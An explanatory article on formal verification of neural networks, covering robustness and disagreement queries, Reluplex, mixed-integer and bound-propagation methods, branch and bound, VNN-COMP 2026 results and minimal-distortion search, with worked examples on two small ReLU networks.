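# Formal verification queries for adversarial examples and for disagreement between neural networks

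## What a verification query asks and what comes back

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that deals with trained neural networks. Formal methods are techniques for proving that a program or a machine behaves as it should, where testing can only sample its behaviour. Run an image classifier on ten thousand photographs and the result covers those ten thousand. A verifier aims at a statement about every image in some region, including the ones nobody has tried. It works on a *verification query*: a set of constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. A program called a solver looks for an input that satisfies all the constraints, or for a proof that no such input exists. (In this field "solver" and "verifier" mean nearly the same thing.)

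A classifier maps a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, to a list of scores, one for each class. It assigns the input to the class with the highest score. The difference between two scores is called a margin, and its size shows how far the network is from changing its choice.

Take a network N with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes, A and B. It has two hidden neurons, and each applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

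h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The score of A is h1 and the score of B is h2. At the point (0.8, 0.4), N computes h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.2, so it classifies the point as A with a margin of 0.2.

A second network, N', is identical to N except that its second neuron has a bias of −0.9 instead of −1, so h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9). Engineers often produce such near-copies, for instance when they prune a network (delete some of its weights to reduce the computation it needs) and retrain what is left. At (0.8, 0.4), N' gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.3, so it also chooses A, with a margin of 0.1.

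### Adversarial examples and distance

An adversarial example is an input that lies close to one the network classifies correctly and yet receives a different class. "Close" needs a measure, and the literature uses three. For a change that adds d1 to the first coordinate, d2 to the second and so on:

- the L∞ norm is the largest of the absolute values |d1|, |d2|, …;
- the L2 norm is √(d1² + d2² + …), ordinary straight-line distance;
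- the L1 norm is the sum |d1| + |d2| + ….

Moving from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.5) is a change of 0.1 in L∞, about 0.14 in L2 and 0.2 in L1. The inputs within a radius ε of a point form a "ball", which in two dimensions is a square for L∞ and a diamond for L1. The L∞ size of a change is at most its L2 size, which is at most its L1 size. The L∞ ball of a given radius therefore contains the other two, so a property proved for every input in it also holds throughout them. The L∞ ball is also the easiest to write down, since it only puts a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. Around (0.8, 0.4) with ε = 0.15, the limits are 0.65 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.95 and 0.25 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.55.

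For images, the radii are tiny. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. One of the contest's benchmarks allows each pixel value to change by up to 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Another benchmark lets anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values change.

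A network is *locally robust* at a point, for a radius ε, if it assigns every input within distance ε of the point the same class as the point itself. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls this the most widely studied property in the field. That class need not be correct. A network can be robust around a photograph of a dog that it classifies as a cat, so benchmark writers normally start from inputs that the network classifies correctly.

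### Why the query states the opposite of the property

Local robustness is a claim about all inputs in a ball. Solvers search for a single input. To get from one to the other, the person who writes the query negates the claim. "Every input in the ball keeps class A" becomes "some input in the ball has a class other than A". Exactly one of these two sentences is true. If the solver finds the class-changing input, the robustness claim is false. If it proves that no such input exists, the claim is true for every point of the ball, and nobody had to visit the points one by one. In symbols, with X for the input region and ψ for the desired condition on the output, Vorobyov and Ilyushin set the two forms beside each other:

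property: for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

query: there is an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) fails

The terms for the answers come from logic. A formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment of values to its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable if no assignment does. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, gives these definitions for logical formulas in general. For a network, the formula joins three parts with "and": the network's own equations (α), the condition on the input (φ_in), and the negation of the output condition that one hopes to prove (¬φ_out). *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which describes the verifier NeuralSAT, uses this notation. Without the equations, the solver could choose outputs that the network would not compute from the input. For N, the equations are the two lines that define h1 and h2.

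The same query can be written as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where P constrains the input and Q the output. This notation is easy to misread because Q usually describes the bad outcome, as *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives a toy example with a single output y. The property to prove is y > −5 for all inputs between −2 and 2, so the constraints describe an input in that range with y ≤ −5. The competition's specification files also define counterexamples, so a property counts as proved when the specification is unsatisfiable.

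### Three queries

Write x0 for the given input, c for its class, and s_j(x) for the score that the network gives class j at x.

A **targeted query** names the wrong class in advance. It describes an input that the network takes for one particular class t:

‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, and s_t(x) > s_j(x) for every class j other than t

An **untargeted query** accepts any wrong class. It is a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or":

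‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, and (s_1(x) > s_c(x), or s_2(x) > s_c(x), or …), with one alternative for each class other than c

Each alternative needs only one comparison, because the network no longer predicts c once any other class outscores it, whichever class scores highest. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) encodes "not class c" as at least one output that exceeds the output for c. On a benchmark with 200 classes, the disjunction has 199 alternatives. A witness for any one of them is enough to answer the query, but a proof that no witness exists has to rule out all 199.

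With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted queries are the same. For N at (0.8, 0.4) and an L∞ radius of 0.15, the query is satisfied by any point in the square 0.65 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.95, 0.25 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.55 where h2 > h1. One such point is (0.8, 0.55), where h1 = 0.25 and h2 = 0.35, so N classifies it as B. It is on the edge of the square because its second coordinate has moved by exactly 0.15.

A **disagreement query** involves two networks and one shared input. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, state it for networks f1 and f2 and an input region X:

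x in X, and for some class k: f1 scores k at least as high as every other class, while f2 scores some class j strictly higher than k

The disagreement query contains no correct label. People can therefore require a new network to do what the old one did even if they can't specify what a network should do, which Teuber and colleagues give as the attraction of such properties. If no input satisfies the query, the two networks choose the same class on every input in X, which is called *top-1 equivalence*. The query can also name the two classes. In *DL2*, a language for querying networks, Fischer, Balunović and colleagues give the example of an image near a given one that the first network classifies as a dog and the second as a cat. Another variant is satisfied by any input at which the two networks' outputs differ by more than a chosen amount δ, regardless of class.

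For N and N' at an L∞ radius of 0.08, the square is 0.72 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.88, 0.32 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.48. It contains the point (0.8, 0.47), which is 0.07 from the centre. Both networks give A a score of 0.33 there, but N gives B 0.27 and so outputs A, while N' gives B 0.37 and outputs B. The networks disagree at this point even though their scores for B differ by at most 0.1 at every input.

N has no adversarial example at this radius. Both of its neurons have positive inputs everywhere in the square, so its margin is (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 1 − 2·x2. Since x2 is at most 0.48, the margin is at least 0.04 and N outputs A throughout. A robustness proof for the old network therefore does not carry over to a copy that differs in one bias. When two networks agree at a point, any disagreement nearby is an adversarial example for at least one of them, in the sense that its class changes, because if both kept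 their class they would still agree. But an adversarial example is not always a disagreement. At (0.8, 0.55) both networks have switched to B, so they still agree.

A query must specify how to treat ties. At (0.8, 0.5), N gives both classes 0.3, so the point is a witness for a query with h2 ≥ h1 but not for one with h2 > h1. In the disagreement query of Teuber and colleagues, the order of the networks matters at such points. With N as f1, (0.8, 0.5) is a witness, because A is among N's top classes and N' scores B higher than A. With N' as f1, it is not a witness, because N' scores B higher than A and N scores no class strictly higher than B. Exact ties are rare on real networks, but a proof must still cover them.

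### The three verdicts

A solver that answers *satisfiable* also returns the input it found, called the witness or the counterexample. An answer of *unsatisfiable* means that no such input exists in the region. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the current standard language for queries, defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true and as unsatisfiable otherwise. An answer of *unknown* means that the solver failed to determine which of the two holds, as does a timeout.

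Suppose a solver computes limits for N's two scores separately on the square of radius 0.08. It finds that the score of A is at least 0.24 and the score of B is at most 0.36, so these limits alone don't rule out a win for B. The formula 1 − 2·x2 shows that no input reaches both extremes at once. A solver that stops at the separate limits has to report unknown, even though the query is unsatisfiable.

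| Query around x0, radius ε | Satisfiable, with a witness | Unsatisfiable | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, class t | The network assigns t to the witness | No input in the ball receives class t; other wrong classes remain possible | Class t may or may not occur in the ball |
| Untargeted | The network is not locally robust at x0 | The network is locally robust at x0 for this radius | Robustness is still open |
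| Disagreement | The two networks choose different classes at the witness; which of them is right needs a separate judgement | The two networks choose the same class throughout the ball, possibly a wrong one | Agreement is still open |

Every entry holds only for the stated ball, except that a witness at one radius is also a witness at any larger radius, and a proof that no witness exists at one radius also covers every smaller radius. At radius 0.04, for example, x2 cannot exceed 0.44, so the margin of A is at least 0.12 in N and at least 0.02 in N'. Both robustness queries and the disagreement query are therefore unsatisfiable at that radius and at every smaller one.

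### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it decides every query of the kind it accepts. A program that returns "unknown" for every query is sound, so soundness alone requires little computation. Completeness requires more computing time, whichever method a solver uses.

Papers differ on whether a verifier that reports a violation where none exists is incomplete or unsound. Such a report can happen when a method encloses the possible outputs in a set that is too large and treats forbidden outputs in that set as ones the network can produce. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, classes this as a failure of completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) classes it as a failure of soundness,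 since its definition of a sound algorithm requires genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs. The difference hardly matters as long as the solver must return its witness, because anyone can run the network on that input and check the class.

When two tools in the competition contradict each other, the one that claims a violation has to prove it, and the organisers check its witness by running it through the network. A correct answer of either kind scores 10 points, an unknown scores zero and a wrong answer loses 150, so a tool that guesses needs fifteen correct answers to offset each wrong one.

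The 2026 results also indicate how much harder proofs are to produce than witnesses. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal baseline that first searches for a witness by following the network's gradients. It then computes bounds on the outputs with a method called CROWN, tightens them with an optimised version, α-CROWN, and answers unknown if they are still inconclusive. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues report 1,007 satisfiable answers for SuperSimple and 1,182 for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, so most of the witnesses the winner found were within reach of a simple search. Using bounds alone, SuperSimple gave 544 unsatisfiable answers, little more than a quarter of the winner's 1,982. Some of this gap arises because SuperSimple took part in only 17 benchmarks, against the winner's 24, but it came close on witnesses despite the same handicap.

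Proofs are also harder to check. A witness is its own evidence, but a reader given only the answer "unsatisfiable" has to trust the solver, its code and its arithmetic, where rounding errors can make the answer wrong. Some tools are not even presented as sound. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, samples the network at many points, refines the most promising ones, and answers "unsatisfiable" if the range of outputs it has seen excludes a violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, since the search could have missed a witness. Bugs can also make a tool wrongly answer "unsatisfiable" when its method is sound in theory. A witness found later exposes the error, but if no other tool can refute the claimed proof, comparing the tools' answers cannot show whether it is right. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of queries for testing verifiers, addresses this case.

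## From gradient attacks to exact solvers, 2013 to 2018

The first searches for adversarial examples used numerical optimisation. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues took an image x and looked for the closest image x' that a network would assign to a chosen wrong class t. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) writes their problem as follows, with distance measured in L2:

minimise ‖x − x'‖², subject to C(x') = t and every pixel of x' lying between 0 and 1

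Here C(x') is the class that the network chooses. It jumps from one value to another, so it has no useful gradient: nothing tells the search which small change to x' would bring it nearer to class t. Szegedy and colleagues therefore moved the class into the quantity to be minimised:

minimise c·‖x − x'‖² + loss(x', t), subject to every pixel of x' lying between 0 and 1

The loss changes smoothly and is small when the network confidently assigns t to x'. The constant c sets how much distance matters. A large c keeps x' near x but may leave its class unchanged, while a small c changes the class but may move x' further than necessary. No single value of c guarantees an adversarial result (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019), so the method repeats the minimisation for a series of values. The attack is called L-BFGS after its minimisation algorithm, which follows the gradient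 and estimates curvature from recent steps.

According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), L-BFGS reliably found adversarial images, which are so sparse that random sampling near an image is an inefficient way to find them. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports an average distortion as low as 0.062 in these experiments, for pixel values between 0 and 1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts that on some datasets people could not see the change, and that the same altered image often fooled networks with different architectures or training data.

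A failed attack, however, does not prove that no adversarial example exists. The search follows the gradient from its starting point and can stop where no small step improves the result, even if there is an adversarial example a little further away. ReLUs make this more likely. A ReLU neuron whose input is negative also outputs zero for all nearby inputs, so the gradient through it is zero and the search cannot detect that activating it would help. Defensive distillation, a training method intended to harden networks, looked effective at first because existing attacks failed against it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* then introduced stronger attacks and found that the defence had only limited value.

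Gradient searches still have this weakness. The 2026 competition included SoundnessBench, a benchmark with witnesses planted where gradient searches have trouble finding them. Ladner and colleagues report that the gradient search in the baseline tool SuperSimple found none of these witnesses, while α,β-CROWN found 45 across the benchmark's 60 queries.

### From slopes to constraints

To show that no adversarial example exists, a method has to account for every input in the region. Pulina and Tacchella built such a method in 2010, before adversarial examples had a name. They replaced each smooth activation function with a coarse approximation that a constraint solver could handle, and refined the approximation whenever the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network. Their networks were tiny, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a single hidden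 layer with 10 to 20 neurons as an example of what the earlier dedicated tools could handle.

ReLU networks were a better starting point because they are piecewise linear. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on (positive input) and which are off, every output is a linear function of the inputs. The query then becomes a linear program, which consists of linear constraints on real-valued variables. Standard solvers can handle many thousands of these constraints.

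Bastani and colleagues (2016) used this by keeping every ReLU in the state it has at the given input and solving the linear program for that one linear region. For N at (0.8, 0.4), both neurons are on, the margin of A is 1 − 2·x2, and the program finds witnesses with x2 above 0.5. But the restriction can exclude every witness. At (0.6, 0.3), the second neuron is off, and B's score is zero throughout the region where it stays off. B can't outscore A in that region, so the linear program has no solution at any radius. Yet N classifies (0.6, 0.55), which is 0.25 away in L∞, as B, with scores of 0.15 for B and 0.05 for A.

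Huang and colleagues (2017) exhaustively searched a finite set of changes to an image, layer by layer. Their guarantee, unlike that of Reluplex, therefore depended on simplifying assumptions about what could happen between those changes.

### Reluplex

One can state a ReLU with input z and output h exactly, as a choice between two linear cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z), or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)

Solvers for such formulas already existed in 2017. These SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers combine a search over logical choices with a procedure for arithmetic. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues found that general solvers ran into this problem in practice, so they designed an algorithm that delays choosing whether each ReLU is on or off for as long as it can.

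Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex") builds on the simplex method for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. When a value breaks one of its limits, simplex corrects it and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. This may push another variable past its limit, which then needs correcting too. Reluplex treats the input z and output h of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows h ≠ max(0, z). It corrects these mismatches as well as broken limits.

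This example uses N at radius 0.15. The inputs of its two neurons are z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x1 + x2 − 1. If the search starts at the centre, its initial values are h1 = z1 = 0.4 and h2 = z2 = 0.2.

1. The query needs h2 to be at least h1, so the solver raises h2 to 0.4. Now h2 no longer matches z2.
2. To repair the pair, the solver raises z2 to 0.4 by moving x2 to 0.6, which is outside the square.
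3. It brings x2 back to 0.55 and moves x1 to 0.85, which keeps z2 at 0.4.
4. This makes z1 equal to 0.3, so the solver lowers h1 to 0.3 as well.

Every constraint now holds, so the solver has found a witness without splitting the query into "on" and "off" cases. The witness is (0.85, 0.55), where N gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.4.

Because repairs alone do not always resolve a query, the implementation split on a neuron after repairing its pair five times. It solved one case and went back for the other if the first led to a contradiction. Two other techniques reduced the number of splits. The solver kept tightening the bounds on each variable, and a neuron whose input could no longer be negative needed no split. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, this often determined the case for all the others. When a contradiction appeared after eight splits but came from the fifth, the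 solver could also undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple, satisfiable queries, with a four-hour limit per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in one second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it was fast exactly when it could avoid splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds each and the other in 93 seconds.

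### The collision-avoidance networks

The main experiment used a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers had explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five inputs (the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading and the two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

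Earlier certification work on the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault somewhere in between. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and searched for violations. Here are seven of the ten, with times totalled over the networks in each row:

| Property | Networks | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | Unsatisfiable | 110 hours |
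| | 4 | Timeout | |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 35 | Satisfiable | 23 hours |
| | 1 | Unsatisfiable | 8 minutes |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (first variant) | 42 | Unsatisfiable | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (second variant) | 42 | Unsatisfiable | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Unsatisfiable | 5.4 hours |
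| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Satisfiable | 11 hours |

Checking the first property alone took 1.5 million splits. The 35 violations of the second arose because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so after an earlier turn they may advise another even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable and that the fault lay in the property. Katz and colleagues also proved local robustness at certain inputs, meaning that small changes to the sensor readings there never alter the advice.

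They described these networks as ten times larger than any that existing methods could verify. They also noted that the program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, so its proofs were not guaranteed to be sound, although rounding errors were kept small.

These times are now out of date. The 2026 competition used an enlarged set of 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered all of them, finding 139 unsatisfiable and 47 satisfiable. SuperSimple, which never splits, answered 92.

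### Why no solver is fast on every query

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that the problem is at least as hard as any other with this property. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The first half of the proof shows that a claim that a query is satisfiable is quick to check if it comes with the on/off state of every ReLU. Fixing those states leaves a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

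The second half turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses such as "a or b or not c" with "and", and asks for true/false values that satisfy every clause. The translation gives each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. One ReLU can then test a clause. For "a or b or not c" it computes

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = ReLU(c − a − b)

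When the inputs are 0 or 1, this expression equals 1 if a and b are false and c is true, which is the only assignment that makes the clause false. Otherwise it equals 0. The sum over all clauses is therefore 0 exactly when the formula is true.

The inputs could still take values such as 0.5. To exclude them, the network can compute for each variable x

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

which is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. A query that requires both sums to be zero has a witness exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast solver for all ReLU queries would thus be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

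The theorem concerns the worst case, so solvers may still do well on the queries people ask. One of the 2026 benchmarks consists of random 3-SAT formulas in this kind of encoding, with up to 100 variables and known answers. Four tools answered all 100 of its queries correctly.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Optimisers such as Gurobi accept a ReLU in another form. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input z of a ReLU is certain to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. A switch a, which must be 0 or 1, then selects the case:

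h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 1, the last line becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z. With a = 0, the middle line becomes h ≤ 0, so h is zero. A neuron is always on if l is positive and always off if u is negative, and in either case it needs no switch. Unstable neurons, which can be on or off, make a query slow to solve.

For N at radius 0.15, the input of h1 lies between 0.10 and 0.70, so this neuron is always on and h1 = x1 − x2. The input z of h2 lies between −0.10 and 0.50, so h2 is unstable. The whole query is:

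0.65 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.95 and 0.25 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.55

h1 = x1 − x2 and z = x1 + x2 − 1

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z, h2 ≤ 0.5·a and h2 ≤ z + 0.1·(1 − a)

h2 ≥ h1, with a equal to 0 or 1

For a = 0, h2 is zero while h1 is at least 0.10, so this case is unsatisfiable. For a = 1, the condition h2 ≥ h1 becomes x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ x1 − x2, which simplifies to x2 ≥ 0.5. The square reaches up to 0.55, so the query is satisfiable. (At exactly 0.5 the scores tie. A witness for a strict win by B needs a slightly larger x2.)

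Cacciola, Frangioni and Lodi (2023), in *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks for Constraints Learning*, use an equivalent encoding to search for adversarial examples, with two constants M in place of −l and u. They warn that the choice of these constants, which are valid as long as they are large enough, can greatly affect the solving time. A solver normally begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and easy. For the neuron h2 at z = 0, the true output is 0. The loosened problem allows an output of up to about 0.083 with the tight limits −0.10 and 0.50, but up to 5 with M = 10 in both places. With M = 10, the loosened problem therefore excludes almost nothing, and the solver has to try the cases one by one.

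Gurobi now detects embedded ReLU networks and tightens the constants automatically, but Cacciola and colleagues report that it still solves such problems in reasonable time only if the network has few layers and neurons. They therefore prune whole neurons before encoding the network, which removes one switch per pruned neuron. The answer then applies to the pruned network, and a proof for one version may not hold for the other, as the example of N and N' shows. Pruning helps if the pruned network is the one that will be used.

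### Bounds, relaxations and splitting

The fastest way to compute the limits l and u is interval arithmetic, which finds a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. For an upper limit, it multiplies positive weights by upper limits and negative weights by lower limits, and for a lower limit it does the reverse. This is the simplest form of *bound propagation*. For N at radius 0.08, it gives the separate limits on the two scores that earlier left the query undecided. They guarantee a margin of only 0.24 − 0.36 = −0.12, although the true minimum is 0.04.

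The method lost this information because it did not track that both scores depend on the same x1. Such losses compound in deep networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic instead of a tighter method for some of the intermediate ranges, the final bounds moved by up to 5.64 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

The tighter method was CROWN, published in 2018. It uses linear expressions instead of a range of numbers, and carries them back through the network until only the inputs remain. At radius 0.08, where both neurons of N are on, the two occurrences of x1 cancel. This leaves the exact margin, 1 − 2·x2, and proves the property.

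An unstable neuron has no single linear expression, so CROWN encloses it between two lines:

λ·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1

Replacing a function with such limits is called a *linear relaxation*. Ehlers (2017) had already added one to a satisfiability solver. His relaxation is the triangle bounded by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the same upper line. The mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle when its switch can take fractional values.

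At radius 0.15, the upper line for h2 is (5/6)·(z + 0.1). Subtracting it from h1 gives a lower limit on the margin:

(x1 − x2) − (5/6)·(x1 + x2 − 0.9) = x1/6 − 11·x2/6 + 0.75

The relaxation's minimum over the square is −0.15, at x1 = 0.65 and x2 = 0.55. The true minimum is −0.10, and interval arithmetic gives 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40. The relaxation is much closer, but it can't determine the answer on its own.

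*Branch and bound* resolves such cases. The solver splits the query in two, computes new bounds for each part, drops any part in which the bounds prove the property, and splits the others again. Here it splits on h2:

- If h2 is off, the margin is x1 − x2, which is at least 0.10. This branch cannot contain a witness.
- If h2 is on, the margin is 1 − 2·x2, which falls to −0.10 at x2 = 0.55. Any point of the square with x2 = 0.55 is a witness.

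Each split on a neuron removes one relaxation. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the query is linear and the solver can decide it, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. Bunel and colleagues (2018) showed that Reluplex, Ehlers's solver and the mixed-integer approach are all forms of branch and bound. They differ in how they compute bounds, what they split and the order in which they split it.

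A solver can also split the input region. At radius 0.08, halving the range of x1 three times produces eight strips, each 0.02 wide. Even plain interval arithmetic then proves the property, giving a margin of at least 0.02 in every strip. Input splitting suits ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. Image classifiers have thousands, and halving the range of one pixel changes very little, so solvers for these networks mostly split on neurons.

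### How the leading verifiers work in 2026

The linear programs inside the early solvers were hard to run in parallel. Bound propagation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 combine bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. The leading example is α,β-CROWN, named after two sets of numbers, α and β, that it adjusts while it runs.

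The α values are the slopes λ of the lower lines. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, but the best choice depends on the query and the rest of the network. α-CROWN starts with some choice of slopes and adjusts them to tighten the bound by gradient ascent, which the early attacks used to search for witnesses. An attack that stops too early may miss a witness, whereas stopping this optimization too early leaves the bound valid but looser than it could have been.

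The β values take account of splits. Consider again the branch of N at radius 0.15 in which h2 is off, so that z = x1 + x2 − 1 is at most zero. The bound of 0.10 given above ignored this condition and used the whole square. For any β of at least zero, adding β·z to the margin can only lower it inside the branch, so the minimum of

(x1 − x2) + β·(x1 + x2 − 1)

over the square is a valid lower bound for the branch. With β = 0 it is 0.10. With β = 1 the expression becomes 2·x1 − 1, whose minimum is 0.30, the exact answer, which the network reaches at (0.65, 0.35). Early branch-and-bound solvers would have run a linear program for this branch. β-CROWN gets its bound from ordinary bound propagation plus a few adjustable numbers, and one pass on a GPU can treat up to hundreds of thousands of branches together, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin.

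Other parts of the tool reduce the number of branches. One derives extra constraints, or cutting planes, from combinations of neuron states that the tool has already ruled out. Another, Clip-and-Verify, added in 2025, removes parts of a branch that cannot contain a witness. According to the developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, this reduced problem size and running time by more than half on one family of control problems. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses the mixed-integer encoding, with limits l and u from α-CROWN. NeuralSAT, another GPU verifier, stays closer to Reluplex's origins in satisfiability solving. It records each impossible combination of neuron states so that it never explores that combination again.

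The networks have grown a great deal since 2017. Ladner and colleagues give these results for α,β-CROWN in 2026:

| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| One ResNet, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
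| VGG-16, ImageNet images | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

Parameter count is a poor predictor of difficulty, since the largest network has a perfect score and one of the smallest has the worst. Some of the VGG-16 queries change only one pixel, which leaves most neurons stable. The transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU, and the designers of that benchmark had removed the queries that a CROWN-like method could already prove. Another entrant, ACT, reported all 200 transformer queries as proved, but the designers had also removed queries with known witnesses, so this benchmark is a poor test of whether such claims are right. The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable neurons by rewriting a network into one that computes exactly the same function but has more of them, which makes the same property harder to prove.

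Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make robustness provable and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 queries, about 5% overall but 14% for one of the networks.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The weights of that layer take up about 4 gigabytes, but the computation needed nearly 27 because it also had to store the linear expressions. Dividing the work between two GPUs halved the memory needed on each. They also found that during branch and bound, the α values take up more memory than the weights, because each neuron needs its own set. Spreading only the weights over more GPUs therefore does not remove the limit.

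## Asking for the smallest perturbation, 2017 to 2019

The verdict of a robustness query depends on the chosen radius. Around (0.8, 0.4), N is robust for a radius of 0.08 but not for 0.15. In 2017 researchers began to compute the *minimal distortion*, which is the smallest radius at which an adversarial example for the input exists. An attack only gives an upper limit on it, since the attack may have missed a closer adversarial example. A proved minimum holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it is a better basis for comparing defences.

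### Binary search over radii

A solver that answers yes-or-no queries can find the minimal distortion by repeated halving. The search keeps a lower end, at which robustness is proved, and an upper end, at which a witness exists. It tests the radius halfway between them. For N at (0.8, 0.4), suppose the search starts with the interval from 0 to 0.16:

| Radius tested | Largest x2 in the square | Verdict | Remaining interval |
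|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.48 | Unsatisfiable | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| 0.12 | 0.52 | Satisfiable | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | Unsatisfiable | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| 0.11 | 0.51 | Satisfiable | 0.10 to 0.11 |

At 0.10 the scores can tie, but this query requires B to win outright. Four more queries narrow the interval to less than 0.001. The search can go faster if a witness lies well inside the allowed radius, because the witness's distance then becomes the upper end. An unknown verdict moves neither end, so a search that runs out of time still leaves a valid but wider interval.

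Queries tend to get harder as the radius approaches the minimum. For N, the smallest margin at radius ε is 0.2 − 2ε for ε up to 0.1. A solver whose bounds are too low by 0.05 can prove robustness up to a radius of 0.075. Between 0.075 and 0.1, the property is still true, but the solver has to split the query to prove it.

### Direct minimisation

A mixed-integer program can treat the radius as one more variable and minimise it. With the ReLU encoding from the previous section, the program for N is:

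minimise ε, subject to

−ε ≤ x1 − 0.8 ≤ ε, −ε ≤ x2 − 0.4 ≤ ε and ε ≤ 0.15

h1 = x1 − x2 and z = x1 + x2 − 1

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z, h2 ≤ 0.5·a and h2 ≤ z + 0.1·(1 − a)

h2 ≥ h1, with a equal to 0 or 1

The constants 0.5 and 0.1 are valid only within a radius of 0.15. That radius is enough because the known witness (0.8, 0.55) is 0.15 away, so the minimum can't be larger. As in the previous section, only a = 1 allows a witness, and a = 1 requires x2 ≥ 0.5. The smallest ε that allows this is 0.1. If the solver stops early, it can report the best witness so far and the lower bound it has proved, which again give an interval containing the minimum.

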